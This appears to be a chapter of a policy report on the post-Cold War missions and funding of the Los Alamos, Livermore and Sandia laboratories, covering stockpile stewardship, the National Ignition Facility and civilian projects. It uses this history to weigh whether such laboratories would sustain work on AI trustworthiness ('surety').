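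But the same task force supported building the National Ignition Facility, and acknowledged that putting the laser at Livermore would strengthen weapons design there. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, predicted that the laboratory's role would differ from the one the task force envisaged, and he was right, since Livermore still designs nuclear weapons. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) described success in the wider effort to define the laboratories' missions as "elusive".

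### Whether the laboratories sought the work

Critics at the time thought the laboratories were just trying to stay in business. The Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Seeking Defense Conversion Work Face Hurdles*, from September 1993, described them as "desperate to preserve their budgets" and marketing everything from supercomputers to advanced materials. Erich Bloch, a former head of the National Science Foundation, wanted to cut the laboratories' budgets drastically and make them prove their worth in the market. Even the Galvin task force, which admired much of their science, complained of "excessive scrambling" for new missions. It thought the laboratories had more money than their traditional work required and could not realistically expect new missions to preserve their size.

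The laboratories replied in the Department of Energy's *The Los Alamos, Sandia, and Livermore Laboratories*, which their staff helped to write in about December 1994. They pointed out that Congress and DOE had "specifically urged" them to work with industry, and that they had worked with manufacturers since the 1940s to turn their designs into weapons. By the time of the report they had signed more than 400 agreements, and companies wanted more projects than the laboratories could afford. In their view, civilian work drew on the skills of the weapons programme and added to them.

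The document was partly a plea for the laboratories' future, so it is not neutral evidence. Its point about demand from companies is weak, because they were asking for subsidised research. But the laboratories were right that politicians had asked for the work. Since 1980, Congress had passed laws to move technology out of federal laboratories, and in 1992 President Bush sent officials around the country to invite companies to use government research. GAO's *DOE's National Laboratories* (1994) described the laboratories as under growing pressure to help with competitiveness.

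But the laboratories had received much the same instruction throughout the 1980s and had done little about it. In 1989, all of DOE's laboratories together earned roughly $900,000 in royalties on about $5 billion in funding. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology earned between $4 million and $16 million a year in the early 1990s on research spending of about $800 million, although it had more freedom in choosing whom to license. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the weapons laboratories' neglect of industry to their defence funding, which had grown by nearly 60 percent in the 1980s, so they did not need another mission.

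The laboratories' attitude changed when the Cold War ended, as we would expect from premise 1. But they also gained the legal power to sign agreements in 1989 and special funding in 1991, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of the three changes mattered most. After 1996 they kept the legal power but lost the special funding, and the agreements dwindled, so the funding evidently mattered more than the legal power.

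This episode supports a modest version of Premise 1. The laboratories did not invent the industrial mission, and they neglected it while weapons work was well funded. They took it up eagerly when it came with money and dropped most of it when the money stopped. By the test set out earlier, the episode also looks partly sponsor-driven, since Congress asked first and the work shrank when Congress lost interest. The two explanations are compatible here because Congress's request had little effect until it served the laboratories' own interests.

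This also bears on premise 5, that nothing offsets the pull of money. The laws of the 1980s gave the laboratories a general instruction to transfer technology but no funding, and they changed little. A law that only required the laboratories to make AI systems trustworthy might have as little effect. DOE's orders on nuclear surety are different because they set specific requirements for work that the weapons programme already pays for.

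### What a mission needs in order to last

The industrial mission had willing laboratories, political support and, for a few years, plenty of money, but it lacked a DOE programme whose managers needed the results. Managers at 10 of the 12 laboratories that GAO surveyed said the lack of an effective senior advocate at DOE headquarters was an important obstacle. An advocate might have protected the special funding for longer, but research managers would still have had little reason to pay for the work from their own budgets once that funding ended.

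The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado shows the difference such a programme makes. DOE's energy efficiency programme paid for most of its cooperative agreements with ordinary research money, because working with industry was part of the programme's purpose. The laboratory's agreements grew from 14 in 1996 to 21 in 2001, while the total across the 12 laboratories fell by almost half. These numbers are small, and agreements at the Idaho laboratory, which also relied on ordinary programme money, fell from 50 to 32. But the energy efficiency programme more than doubled its spending on such agreements over the same years, to $40 million, which was about half of DOE's total spending on them in 2001.

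Work on AI surety could survive the loss of a special fund if the people who run weapons programmes had to know that an AI-based simulation was trustworthy before they could use it, because they might then pay for the work themselves. They would probably treat it as they treated the industrial agreements if they saw it as a public service that Congress had asked for.

A new mission also needs to be in a field that no stronger agency already dominates. Oak Ridge had learned this a generation earlier, when its nuclear work seemed to be running out and its director, Alvin Weinberg, looked for large national problems that suited its staff. The laboratory took up desalination, civil defence, large-scale biology and environmental research, but none of these brought the generous funding or the freedom of its nuclear work. By 1974 other agencies supplied only 15 percent of its money, and Weinberg's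 big initiatives had broken up into small projects. When budgets tightened, the biology work went back to the National Institutes of Health, which already dominated the field. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that it would be hard to attract the same support for other public missions as for national defence.

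## Stockpile stewardship as a replacement for nuclear testing

While the laboratories were signing agreements with industry, their leaders were negotiating the future of their old mission. The United States was about to stop testing nuclear weapons, and the laboratories had always relied on tests to learn whether their designs worked. Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing, has lasted, and it brought the laboratories far more money than industry did.

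### The bargain over the test ban

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that suspended US tests for nine months. It allowed up to 15 tests after that, to fix specific problems of safety or reliability, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. The following spring Hazel O'Leary, the new Secretary of Energy, received a request to approve all 15. Los Alamos and Livermore wanted six each, and the other three were for the United Kingdom, which used the American test site in Nevada.

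O'Leary astonished her staff by asking to hear the arguments first. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, the physicist von Hippel (2019) described the meeting that followed, which he attended as a sceptic. The only new safety feature the laboratories wanted to test was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already rejected it. The laboratories also did not seem to have a specific worry about the reliability of any weapon. When it became clear that O'Leary was not persuaded, Al Narath, Sandia's director, told her in effect that the laboratories could "see it your way" if they got as much money for not testing as they had been getting for testing.

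This is the most direct evidence of a bargain, but it has weaknesses. Von Hippel was recalling the remark 26 years later, and he had campaigned against testing. Narath had the least to lose from a ban, since Sandia does not design the nuclear explosive. Still, the government's next actions were consistent with a bargain.

President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993. That November, the White House directive *U.S. Policy on Stockpile Stewardship Under an Extended Moratorium* (1993) ordered a programme to maintain confidence in the weapons without tests and acknowledged that it would need more money and new facilities. Von Hippel, who had by then joined the White House science office, found that a National Security Council official was requiring the budget office to provide at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme and to give the laboratories great freedom in spending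 it. Each laboratory director specified the investments he considered essential to his support for a test ban.

Victor Reis, who took charge of DOE's weapons programmes in August 1993, turned these wishes into a plan. He asked each director to send him a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist, and told them they would probably not build or test any more weapons. He recalled in Spivey (2020), *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, that the laboratories were sceptical but willing to try "if resources were available". His team recommended one major project for each laboratory: a giant laser for Livermore, an X-ray machine for photographing implosions from two directions for Los Alamos, and a complex for making microelectronics for Sandia.

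*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the team expected the new strategy to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the nuclear testing programme, and that there would be no peace dividend. The comparison must refer to the whole weapons effort that the tests served, because the operating costs of testing itself were only $458 million in fiscal year 1992.

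A second round of negotiation, in 1995, concerned how small an explosion a treaty should forbid. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, described it in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*. Most of the officials and experts who met that spring at the military's Strategic Command wanted to keep tests with yields equivalent to up to a few hundred tons of TNT. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later asked the three laboratory directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not say they did, but he could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. He thought the general would have recommended testing if the directors had insisted.

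In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He attached six conditions, known as safeguards. The first two were a stewardship programme and the upkeep of modern nuclear laboratories. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for a weapon they considered critical. Hecker promised to make the policy work, but asked officials not to present him as a supporter of the treaty. Reis then took the directors to Congress and the budget office to argue that anyone who wanted both a test ban and reliable weapons would have to pay for them.

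### What the government promised and what it paid

Reis (1997) told senators in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs* that when Clinton sent them the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1997, his administration committed to about $4.5 billion for stewardship in fiscal year 1999 and to using that sum as the baseline for later years. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, a late-1990s critique in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the promise as $4.5 billion a year for ten years and says it was made before the treaty was signed in 1996.

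The table shows the weapons budget in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 1995 figure comes from the critique, the 1997 to 2000 figures come from Medalia's briefing for Congress, *Nuclear Weapons* (2001), and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service (2004).

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | 3,200 |
| 1997 | 3,710 | 3,911 |
| 1998 | 4,044 | 4,147 |
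| 1999 | 4,500 | 4,400 |
| 2000 | 4,531 | 4,444 |
| 2002 | – | 5,429 |
| 2003 | – | 5,954 |
| 2004 | – | 6,273 |

DOE rearranged its budget categories in 2001, so the later figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. The 1998 request also excludes about $1 billion in advance construction funding that DOE sought and Congress refused. Even so, the government clearly kept its promise. Congress provided slightly less than $4.5 billion in 1999 and 2000, and then well over that amount.

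In October 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. A few months later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* predicted that political support for stockpile stewardship would "almost surely wane". But the weapons budget grew by 41 percent over the next four years.

### How the laboratories judge a weapon without exploding it

Stewardship begins with inspection. Each year the armed forces send back a sample of every type of weapon, and technicians take these apart to look for defects. If they find one, engineers work out whether it affects safety or performance, and if it does, the production plants make a replacement part. Reis compared the process to taking a car to a mechanic, but weapons, unlike cars, contain plutonium, enriched uranium and tritium, which decay and change the materials around them.

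The engineers then have to judge what a defect would do in an explosion they can't set off. They divide the explosion into stages and test each separately. They check the firing signals by flying real weapons with inert parts in place of the nuclear ones. The next stage is the implosion, in which conventional explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium called the pit. At Los Alamos, scientists implode a pit made of a substitute metal and photograph it with X-rays.

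"Subcritical" experiments use real plutonium, but too little of it, or in the wrong arrangement, to sustain a chain reaction. The laboratories conducted 13 of them between 1997 and 2000, in tunnels about 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, partly to learn whether old plutonium behaves differently from new.

Computer simulation puts the stages back together. A simulation has to predict the result of each separate experiment and match the records of past nuclear tests, of which the United States carried out more than 1,000. The test records matter because a simulation could match every small experiment and still be wrong about how the stages combine. These simulations needed far faster computers than any that existed in 1993, and the laboratories helped create them.

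The planners also had a deadline. Hecker explained that confidence in the weapons rested at first on the people who had designed and tested them. The new methods had to be ready while those people were still there to try them out, so that trust in the methods could grow as the designers retired. In 1997 Reis expected most of the designers with test experience to be gone in about ten years. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense and of energy who opposed the treaty, thought stewardship might begin to halt the decline in confidence around 2010, but that nobody could say how far confidence would have fallen by then.

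### The yearly assessment

Before 1995, a laboratory director certified a weapon once, when it entered the stockpile. Since then the directors have had to assess the weapons every year. They and the head of Strategic Command advise the secretaries of defense and energy, who report to the president on whether each type of weapon remains safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing.

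Both Hecker and Reis credit Shalikashvili with making the question annual. Hecker had told officials how hard it would be for a future director to go to the president unprompted and say he had lost confidence in a weapon. A director who is asked every year can give bad news in answer to a routine question. Reis thought the procedure worked because it put the laboratories' scientific reputations at stake.

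According to Reis and colleagues, every assessment up to 2016 ended with a letter certifying the stockpile. That record is limited evidence that the weapons are sound, because assessors who were afraid to report problems would also have certified them. Some advocates of a return to testing believe this has happened and consider the process partly political.

### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories express much of their confidence as the ratio of margin, M, to uncertainty, U. The margin is the difference between how well they expect a part of the weapon to perform and the minimum it must achieve for the weapon to work. The uncertainty is how far wrong those two figures could plausibly be.

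Here is an example with invented numbers. A thermonuclear weapon has a first stage, built around the pit, whose energy sets off a second stage. Suppose designers expect the first stage to release 10 units of energy and the second to need at least 7, so the margin is 3. They could be wrong by 1 unit about the energy released and by 0.5 about the energy needed. If they add the two errors, which is the cautious method, the uncertainty is 1.5 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Even if both errors went the wrong way, the first stage would release 9 units and the second would need 7.5.

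Thirty years later, the designers expect the aged first stage to release 9 units. They know less about old plutonium, so they could be wrong by 1.5. The margin has fallen to 2 and the uncertainty has risen to 2, so the ratio is 1. In the worst plausible case, the first stage would release 7.5 units and the second would need exactly 7.5.

A ratio of 1 means that the known uncertainties could use up the whole margin, leaving nothing to cover a mistake that nobody has thought of. It doesn't mean that the weapon has an even chance of failing, because the best estimate is still that it will work with 2 units to spare. Below 1, the weapon would fail in the worst plausible case.

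The laboratories can raise the ratio by increasing the margin or reducing the error. If a change to the weapon added 2 units to the energy released, the margin would double and the ratio would return to 2. Von Hippel reports that the laboratories have done something like this by putting more tritium and deuterium gas into the pit to boost the explosion. Alternatively, experiments on old plutonium, which employ many more physicists, might cut the error in the energy released from 1.5 to 0.5, which would also bring the ratio back to 2.

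The weak point of the ratio is U, because the laboratories estimate it themselves and can't include what they have overlooked. According to the critique in Issues in Science and Technology, stewardship replaced objective measures of reliability with a subjective confidence that only the laboratories could supply. That is too harsh on the parts of the work that experiments can check, but outsiders have little means of telling whether an estimate of U is too high or too low. A laboratory that wants research money has a reason to find the uncertainty large, though not so large that its director can't sign off on the weapons.

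### The National Ignition Facility

The laser that Livermore asked for became the National Ignition Facility, the most expensive of the stewardship projects. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The capsule briefly reaches temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion, and weapons physicists can compare the results with the predictions of their computer codes. Ignition, the goal that gave the facility its name, means getting more energy out of the fusion fuel than the laser delivered to the target.

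The critique gave the construction cost as $1.2 billion and warned that the laser might not work. Von Hippel puts the eventual cost at $3.5 billion. Livermore finished the laser in 2009 but missed its goal of reaching ignition by the end of fiscal year 2012.

The best computer codes had predicted that ignition was possible at this scale. Reis and colleagues explained in 2016 that the beams had pushed on the capsule unevenly and that small flaws in it had distorted the implosion much more than expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, roughly a thousandth as thick as a human hair, could spoil the result. The error embarrassed Livermore, but it also supported the case for experiments, since expert designers had trusted a simulation of an implosion that turned out to be wrong.

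Progress was slow until August 2021, when an experiment released more than 1.3 megajoules, 25 times the record set in 2018, according to Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021). The facility achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, ten years later than planned, when the fuel released 3.15 megajoules from about 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In April 2025 it reached 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes to a better target and better delivery of the laser light. These figures exclude the much larger amount of electricity the laser uses, so the facility is still far from being a power source.

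The National Ignition Facility is now used mainly for weapons work. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, its director, Brunton (2026), reported the facility's first experiment to use a high fusion yield for modernising the stockpile. He also reported that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) approved an upgrade to raise that energy. It justified the upgrade by the need to assess and modernise nuclear weapons (*NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade*, 2026).

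The long delay also shows that ignition was not necessary to vouch for the existing weapons in those years, since the directors gave their yearly judgements for a quarter of a century before the facility achieved it. The facility contributed in other ways. For example, scientists used it to measure the structure of plutonium under high pressure, and it gave weapons physicists difficult problems to practise on. It is hard to say whether that was worth $3.5 billion, but a cheaper machine might have done much of it.

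### A work programme or a technical need

The critique called stewardship "a political payoff" to the laboratories for dropping their opposition to a test ban. It argued that the laboratories lost their customers when testing stopped and chose to find a new rationale for weapons work rather than convert to civilian work, where their prospects were uncertain. The critique recommended "curatorship" instead, in which a small staff would inspect the weapons and replace worn parts with new ones of the same design. That would have saved about $2.6 billion of the $4.53 billion that DOE requested for fiscal year 2000.

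Reis and other defenders replied that the weapons were ageing, that the people who understood them were retiring and that no new models were available to replace them. The dispute depends mainly on whether a plant can make a faithful copy of an old part. If it can, engineers can replace a cracked part and don't need to simulate the effect of the crack. Reis told senators that some of the old factories had closed and that new manufacturing methods could introduce new defects. This was a serious problem for pits, since the plant that made them, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, had shut down. His argument is less convincing for ordinary parts, which engineers can test fully without a nuclear explosion.

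The government's decisions about what to cut and keep offer some evidence for both sides. Spending on test operations fell from $458 million in fiscal year 1992 to $167 million in 1995 and stayed below $200 million for the rest of the decade. DOE planned to shrink the production complex to a fifth of its Cold War size. But all three laboratories survived, even though the Galvin task force had thought one design laboratory would eventually be enough. Each got a large new facility and a powerful computer. A purely technical plan would probably not have divided the work so evenly. Von Hippel says some people in the Clinton administration considered Livermore redundant and that the laser gave it "a lifeline".

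The even split is good evidence that the laboratories' interests shaped the programme. The money is less likely to have bought their support for the treaty. In 1999, while they were receiving the money, the directors told the Senate that they were uncertain about the future of the stockpile without tests, and Sandia's director called the treaty a bad idea, according to Hecker. The Republican Congress had also added money to Clinton's requests for 1997 and 1998, and the budget kept growing after the Senate rejected the treaty.

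The critique answers that the production plants had joined the programme and brought the support of their own members of Congress. It quotes an insider who said that "by themselves the labs could not pull the train." But the moratorium had also survived, so the country still had weapons that it could not test, and the need to maintain them would by itself explain much of the continued spending. The bargain probably explains why stewardship was so large and why every laboratory had a share, but the technical need better explains why it lasted.

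The evidence for premise 1 of the incentive argument is suggestive. Hecker said he would rather have a vigorous stewardship programme without tests than an occasional test without the programme, because only the programme would keep talented scientists at the laboratory. Some supporters of testing accused him of selling out. His choice protected staff and money, as premise 1 predicts, but it was also sensible if he cared only about the weapons, since an occasional test is of little use to people who can't interpret the result. Premise 2 has less support, because from the mid-1990s the core mission again paid for most of what the laboratories wanted.

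### Whether stewardship was surety work

Only part of stockpile stewardship was surety work in the narrow sense, because much of its physics concerns reliability. But stewardship did pay people to look for faults and to state how sure they were, and AI surety would require the same kind of work.

Stockpile stewardship paid the laboratories well because the government needed their judgement. The president and the military had given up nuclear tests and could not judge the weapons themselves, so they required a signed judgement from the only people qualified to give one. A refusal to sign could have led the country to leave a treaty. Careful assessment was therefore the laboratories' main product, and it brought in the money for experiments and computers. Premise 4, that surety earns less than other work and hinders it, would have been false of nuclear weapons in these years.

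One finding suggests that the assessors did more than look after their own interests. When stewardship began, many experts feared that helium from radioactive decay would collect in the plutonium and make it swell and weaken. Los Alamos and Livermore studied old pits, and also new alloys that they had aged artificially with a faster-decaying form of plutonium. In October 2006 they reported that most pits would last 85 years or more. The two laboratories were then competing to design a replacement warhead, and a shorter lifetime would have helped the case for building one. Congress did not authorise further development of either design. (The scientists still lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves under the force of the explosives.)

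The stewardship arrangement may not transfer easily to AI. A fault in a warhead usually brought the laboratories more work, because someone had to study and fix it, whereas a fault in an AI-based simulation would be more likely to delay work. AI surety would also need a customer who cannot proceed without the laboratories' sign-off.

### The move to new warheads and faster prototypes

Reis had told the laboratories that they would be looking after old weapons, but that has gradually changed. Zupo traces the change partly to a bargain over the New START arms treaty with Russia. As with the test ban, the Senate's approval was tied to weapons spending, and Zupo argues that the laboratories helped to win a commitment to rebuild the arsenal in return for ratification.

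Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told Congress in April 2026 that his agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons quickly (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists seven warhead programmes running at once. One of them, the W93 for submarine missiles, is due to enter development engineering in fiscal year 2027.

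Speed is now an explicit goal. In 2025 NNSA set up a team to demonstrate new systems within two years and have them ready for the military two years later. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that Congress had told the agency to create a rapid capabilities programme, and that NNSA requested $499 million for it, up from $305 million for the offices it replaced. Liang also finds hints in the budget request of three new designs, one of which is probably a bomb for destroying deeply buried targets.

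NNSA still funds careful assessment. In the same request it asked for $1.5 billion for the experiments and analysis that support judgements about the stockpile, three times the sum for rapid prototypes. But assessment is getting harder. Assessors could check simulations of the old weapons against tests of the same designs. The further a new design departs from those, the less useful the test records are, and the uncertainty in the ratio, U, rises. A designer can compensate by building in a larger margin, as the laboratories proposed to do with the replacement warhead, but this can make a weapon heavier. The laboratories will have to balance margin against weight while their sponsor is asking for a prototype in two years.

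## Energy, climate, genome and security work for other sponsors

Stockpile stewardship gave the laboratories a core mission that could continue after nuclear testing ended. They also kept working on other problems, some of them far removed from warheads, such as the human genome. This work helps test premise 1, that managers choose missions for money, staff and independence, because the laboratories proposed some of the projects and sponsors proposed others.

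### Laser enrichment of uranium

Most power reactors need uranium that contains more of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, than natural uranium does. In the 1970s Livermore began developing a way to separate the isotopes with lasers. Engineers vaporise uranium metal and illuminate the vapour with a laser tuned so precisely that it strips electrons only from the uranium-235 atoms. This leaves those atoms with an electric charge, so charged plates can collect them.

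The project suited a weapons laboratory, which had laser physicists and long experience with uranium. It also had a military use, since the research covered special nuclear materials, the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. But Livermore's researchers concentrated on reactor fuel because the market was large. Reactors needed more than 1,000 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, at over $600 a kilogram.

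Los Alamos had a rival laser process, which the government dropped after a review in the early 1980s. In 1985 Livermore's process also beat an advanced centrifuge designed by a group of companies including Boeing. It became the country's only advanced enrichment programme, according to the National Academies. Its budget that year was more than $100 million, probably about a tenth of Livermore's spending.

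The sponsor then changed twice. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1991) suggested that Congress consider giving the process to a new government corporation, which would have to get private investors to finance it. Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) the next year, and DOE agreed in April 1995 to transfer the programme to it. Nuclear Engineering International called this the largest technology transfer in Livermore's history. Livermore and its industrial partners completed a pilot plant in 1997 and ran it for more than a year and a half, processing several thousand kilograms of uranium.

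Meanwhile, the government privatised USEC. Less than a year later, on 9 June 1999, the company's board voted to suspend the project, as Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999) reported. USEC had spent about $100 million on it since leaving government and thought the remaining technical problems would cost too much to solve. It turned to an Australian laser process and to centrifuges, which had lost out to Livermore's laser method in 1985. The decision put at risk the jobs of 200 Livermore employees and 300 contractors, and Livermore tried to find other work for many of the employees. By then the technology had cost about $2 billion.

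Livermore had little control over this outcome, because an energy technology normally succeeds by moving from the laboratory to a company, which can drop it for commercial reasons. Even if USEC had built a full-scale plant, Livermore would probably have kept only a supporting role. But the president needs a judgement on the nuclear stockpile every year, so a manager who wanted dependable income would have had good reason to prefer weapons work.

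### The laser-fusion power plant

About a decade later Livermore proposed another large energy project, a power plant called Laser Inertial Fusion Energy, or LIFE, based on its giant laser, the National Ignition Facility. Dunne, the head of the programme, made the case for it in *An Energy Revolution Needs LIFE*, published in the laboratory's magazine in July 2011. He presented energy supply as a national security problem and the project as "ideally suited to the capability, character, and history of the Laboratory". He expected the laser to achieve ignition soon and a demonstration plant to follow in the 2020s.

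The plant was much further from the existing machine than this timetable implied. It would have had to implode 1.3 million fuel capsules a day, or about 15 a second, while the National Ignition Facility could fire only once or twice a day, according to Physics Today's *Livermore ends LIFE* (2014). The plant also needed a new type of laser and a way to mass-produce precise capsules. Then Livermore missed its deadline for ignition. An experiment in September 2013 counted as a significant milestone but released only about 1 percent as much energy as the laser had supplied. *LLNL Terminates 'LIFE' Program to Commercialize Laser Fusion Energy* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that the laboratory shelved the programme early in 2014, when it was facing scrutiny from Congress.

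Other fusion researchers thought Livermore had damaged its own reputation. Robert McCrory, who ran the University of Rochester's laser fusion laboratory, complained of "overpromising and overselling". His laboratory depended on the same federal programme, so he had a stake in the matter. But David Crandall, who had spent his last two years at DOE studying the prospects for laser-fusion energy, also called Livermore's advocacy "a huge mistake" in Laser Focus World's *2014 laser fusion budgets*. He thought it made no sense to plan an energy programme before anyone had achieved ignition.

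LIFE fits premise 1 best of the projects in this section, because the laboratory promoted it before any sponsor had agreed to pay for a plant. But it is weaker evidence that the laboratory needed the work to survive. Livermore's acting director said that ending the programme would not lead to job losses, and Crandall thought the delay in reaching ignition was no crisis for stockpile stewardship. The laser's own budget was falling at the time, and Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility faces an uncertain future* (2013) reported that the facility was concentrating on weapons science. Livermore could take on an ambitious energy project because its staff had weapons work to return to.

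Weapons money still pays for most fusion research at Livermore. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* for the lab shows $433 million for laser fusion from the weapons account in fiscal year 2025, and $13.9 million from the Office of Science's fusion energy programme.

### Climate models

Weapons designers and climate scientists both use large computers to calculate how fluids move and exchange heat. They divide the fluid into cells and calculate what passes between neighbouring cells in each short time step. Cecil Leith, a Livermore physicist, wrote one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere around 1960. DOE later became the main sponsor of the laboratories' climate work because it wanted to know how burning fossil fuels would affect the climate. The money comes from the Office of Science's biological and environmental research programme.

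In 1989 DOE set up a programme at Livermore to compare climate models from around the world. Modellers had been testing their models in different ways, so nobody could tell whether two models gave different results because they represented the climate differently or because they started from different assumptions. Livermore's scientists helped organise a common experiment in which about 30 groups ran their atmosphere models with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 1988. The scientists could then compare every model with the weather records for those years and see which errors all the models shared and which were peculiar to one. Similar comparisons now provide much of the evidence on future climate in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

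Los Alamos specialised in oceans and ice. In the early 1990s its researchers wrote an ocean model for the laboratory's new parallel computers, and then a sea ice model that forecasters and climate scientists in several countries adopted. In 2014 DOE brought its laboratories together to build a single model of the whole Earth system, designed for its own supercomputers. Livermore leads the project, Los Alamos supplies the ocean and ice components, and Sandia works on the numerical methods. The laboratories released the first version in 2018.

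The comparison programme is the closest civilian precedent for AI surety among these projects, because DOE paid a weapons laboratory to test other people's models. The tests measure a model's accuracy, not whether anyone could misuse it, so this isn't surety in the narrow sense. But the programme shows that a weapons laboratory can do independent testing for decades and gain an international reputation for it. It also partly supports premise 4, that such work earns less, because climate research has never brought Livermore much money. All the laboratory's biological and environmental research came to $33 million in 2025, or 1.2 percent of its DOE funding.

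### The human genome

DOE's interest in genetics grew out of research on the effects of the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission had studied whether radiation caused mutations in the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and in their children, and its successors wanted better ways to detect such changes in DNA. Livermore and Los Alamos had developed machines that sort cells and chromosomes one at a time as they flow past a laser. Los Alamos had also housed GenBank, the national database of DNA sequences, since 1982.

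Charles DeLisi, who ran DOE's health and environmental research, proposed in the mid-1980s that the department sequence the entire human genome. DOE held a meeting in Santa Fe in March 1986 to discuss the idea. The geneticist David Botstein mocked it as a programme for unemployed bomb-makers, although the laboratories' weapons funding was growing strongly in the 1980s and the proposal came from DOE's headquarters, not from a laboratory director. Premise 1 fits the politicians somewhat better. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, where Los Alamos and Sandia are, championed the project partly because he wanted the laboratories to have work if the arms race ended.

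The National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon joined DOE and outspent it by at least two to one. Los Alamos mapped chromosome 16 and Livermore chromosome 19. In 1997 DOE combined their work with that of the civilian Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in a Joint Genome Institute. The institute sequenced chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, roughly a tenth of the genome, before the international project ended in 2003. The institute then moved on to plants and microbes, and Berkeley now manages it.

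The weapons laboratories therefore contributed to the Human Genome Project without gaining a lasting mission from it. As with Oak Ridge's biology in the 1970s, the NIH already dominated the field. But the laboratories found another customer for some of their skills. Livermore and Los Alamos built an air-monitoring system that could identify dangerous microbes by their DNA, and used it at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City in February 2002. The government developed its national system for detecting biological attacks from it.

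### Security work after 2001

Bob Webster and Nancy Jo Nicholas, two senior managers at Los Alamos, said of the period before the September 2001 attacks in HSToday's *State of WMD*, "We weren't sure what the future held." After the attacks, people at the laboratory asked what would have happened if the terrorists had used an improvised nuclear device, and whether terrorists might yet obtain a stolen one. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and the new department turned to the DOE laboratories for technical help.

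Much of the work used the laboratories' knowledge of weapons to detect weapons activity by other countries and terrorist groups. Sensors on satellites can reveal new tunnels at a nuclear site or unusual traffic at a terrorist camp. Instruments that detect vibrations, sound and radioactive particles help analysts tell a nuclear test from an accident at a chemical plant. Webster and Nicholas say that it "takes a weapons lab to find a weapons lab". As managers, they naturally present the change as a response to the country's needs. But they also recall that the future role of nuclear weapons had seemed unclear, so the laboratory needed the new work too.

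NNSA, which is part of DOE, sponsors some of this security work. Its budget for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and countering nuclear terrorism provided the three laboratories with $996 million in fiscal year 2025. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and Homeland Security sponsor most of the rest, as work for others. All outside sponsors together paid the three laboratories about $2.1 billion that year. Security work has therefore brought in far more than climate research, and unlike laser enrichment, it does not depend on a single customer.

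### The attempt to become national security laboratories

By 2008 DOE wanted to make the wider role official. The Secretary of Energy signed a statement, *A Future Vision for NNSA's National Security Laboratories*, which promised to turn the nuclear weapons complex into a "National Security Enterprise". The 1999 law that created NNSA had already called the three institutions national security laboratories. The statement said that the laboratories could develop centres of excellence and that NNSA would work with other agencies. It called for "investments by the broader national security community" but did not specify who would pay or how much. It also said that the broader role would require stability in the nuclear mission.

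The National Academies supported the change a few years later and thought it was "well underway". They recommended that Congress consider endorsing it while recognising the stockpile as the core mission. They also noted that the 2010 charter had not solved the funding problem, since other agencies still rarely paid for buildings or major equipment. NNSA could not provide long-term support for other agencies' work, so the laboratories mostly had to do it with the buildings and equipment they already had.

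Turpen (2013) was much less impressed, arguing that the laboratories and the government bodies above them had "clung too tightly" to nuclear weapons and failed to adapt to more diffuse threats. She thought policymakers, bureaucrats and programme managers could all share the blame, and she wanted the government to fund a more nimble research enterprise with a mandate to address current threats.

The National Academies and Turpen disagree partly over what counts as change. The Academies could point to a wide range of security projects and to laboratory leaders who wanted more of them. Turpen was concerned with ownership and investment, and the later budgets support her on those. Weapons work makes up 88 to 89 percent of the DOE money requested for each of the three laboratories in fiscal year 2027, up from 83 to 85 percent in 2025.

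### Who pays each laboratory

The table shows fiscal year 2025 funding in millions of dollars. The Department of Energy (DOE) rows come from the department's table for Livermore and its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). The figures for outside sponsors come from DOE's report to Congress on fiscal year 2025.

| Source of money | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
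| Weapons account | 4,124 | 2,405 | 3,001 |
| Non-proliferation and counter-terrorism | 409 | 259 | 328 |
| Office of Science | 84 | 56 | 60 |
| Environmental clean-up | 304 | 2 | 0 |
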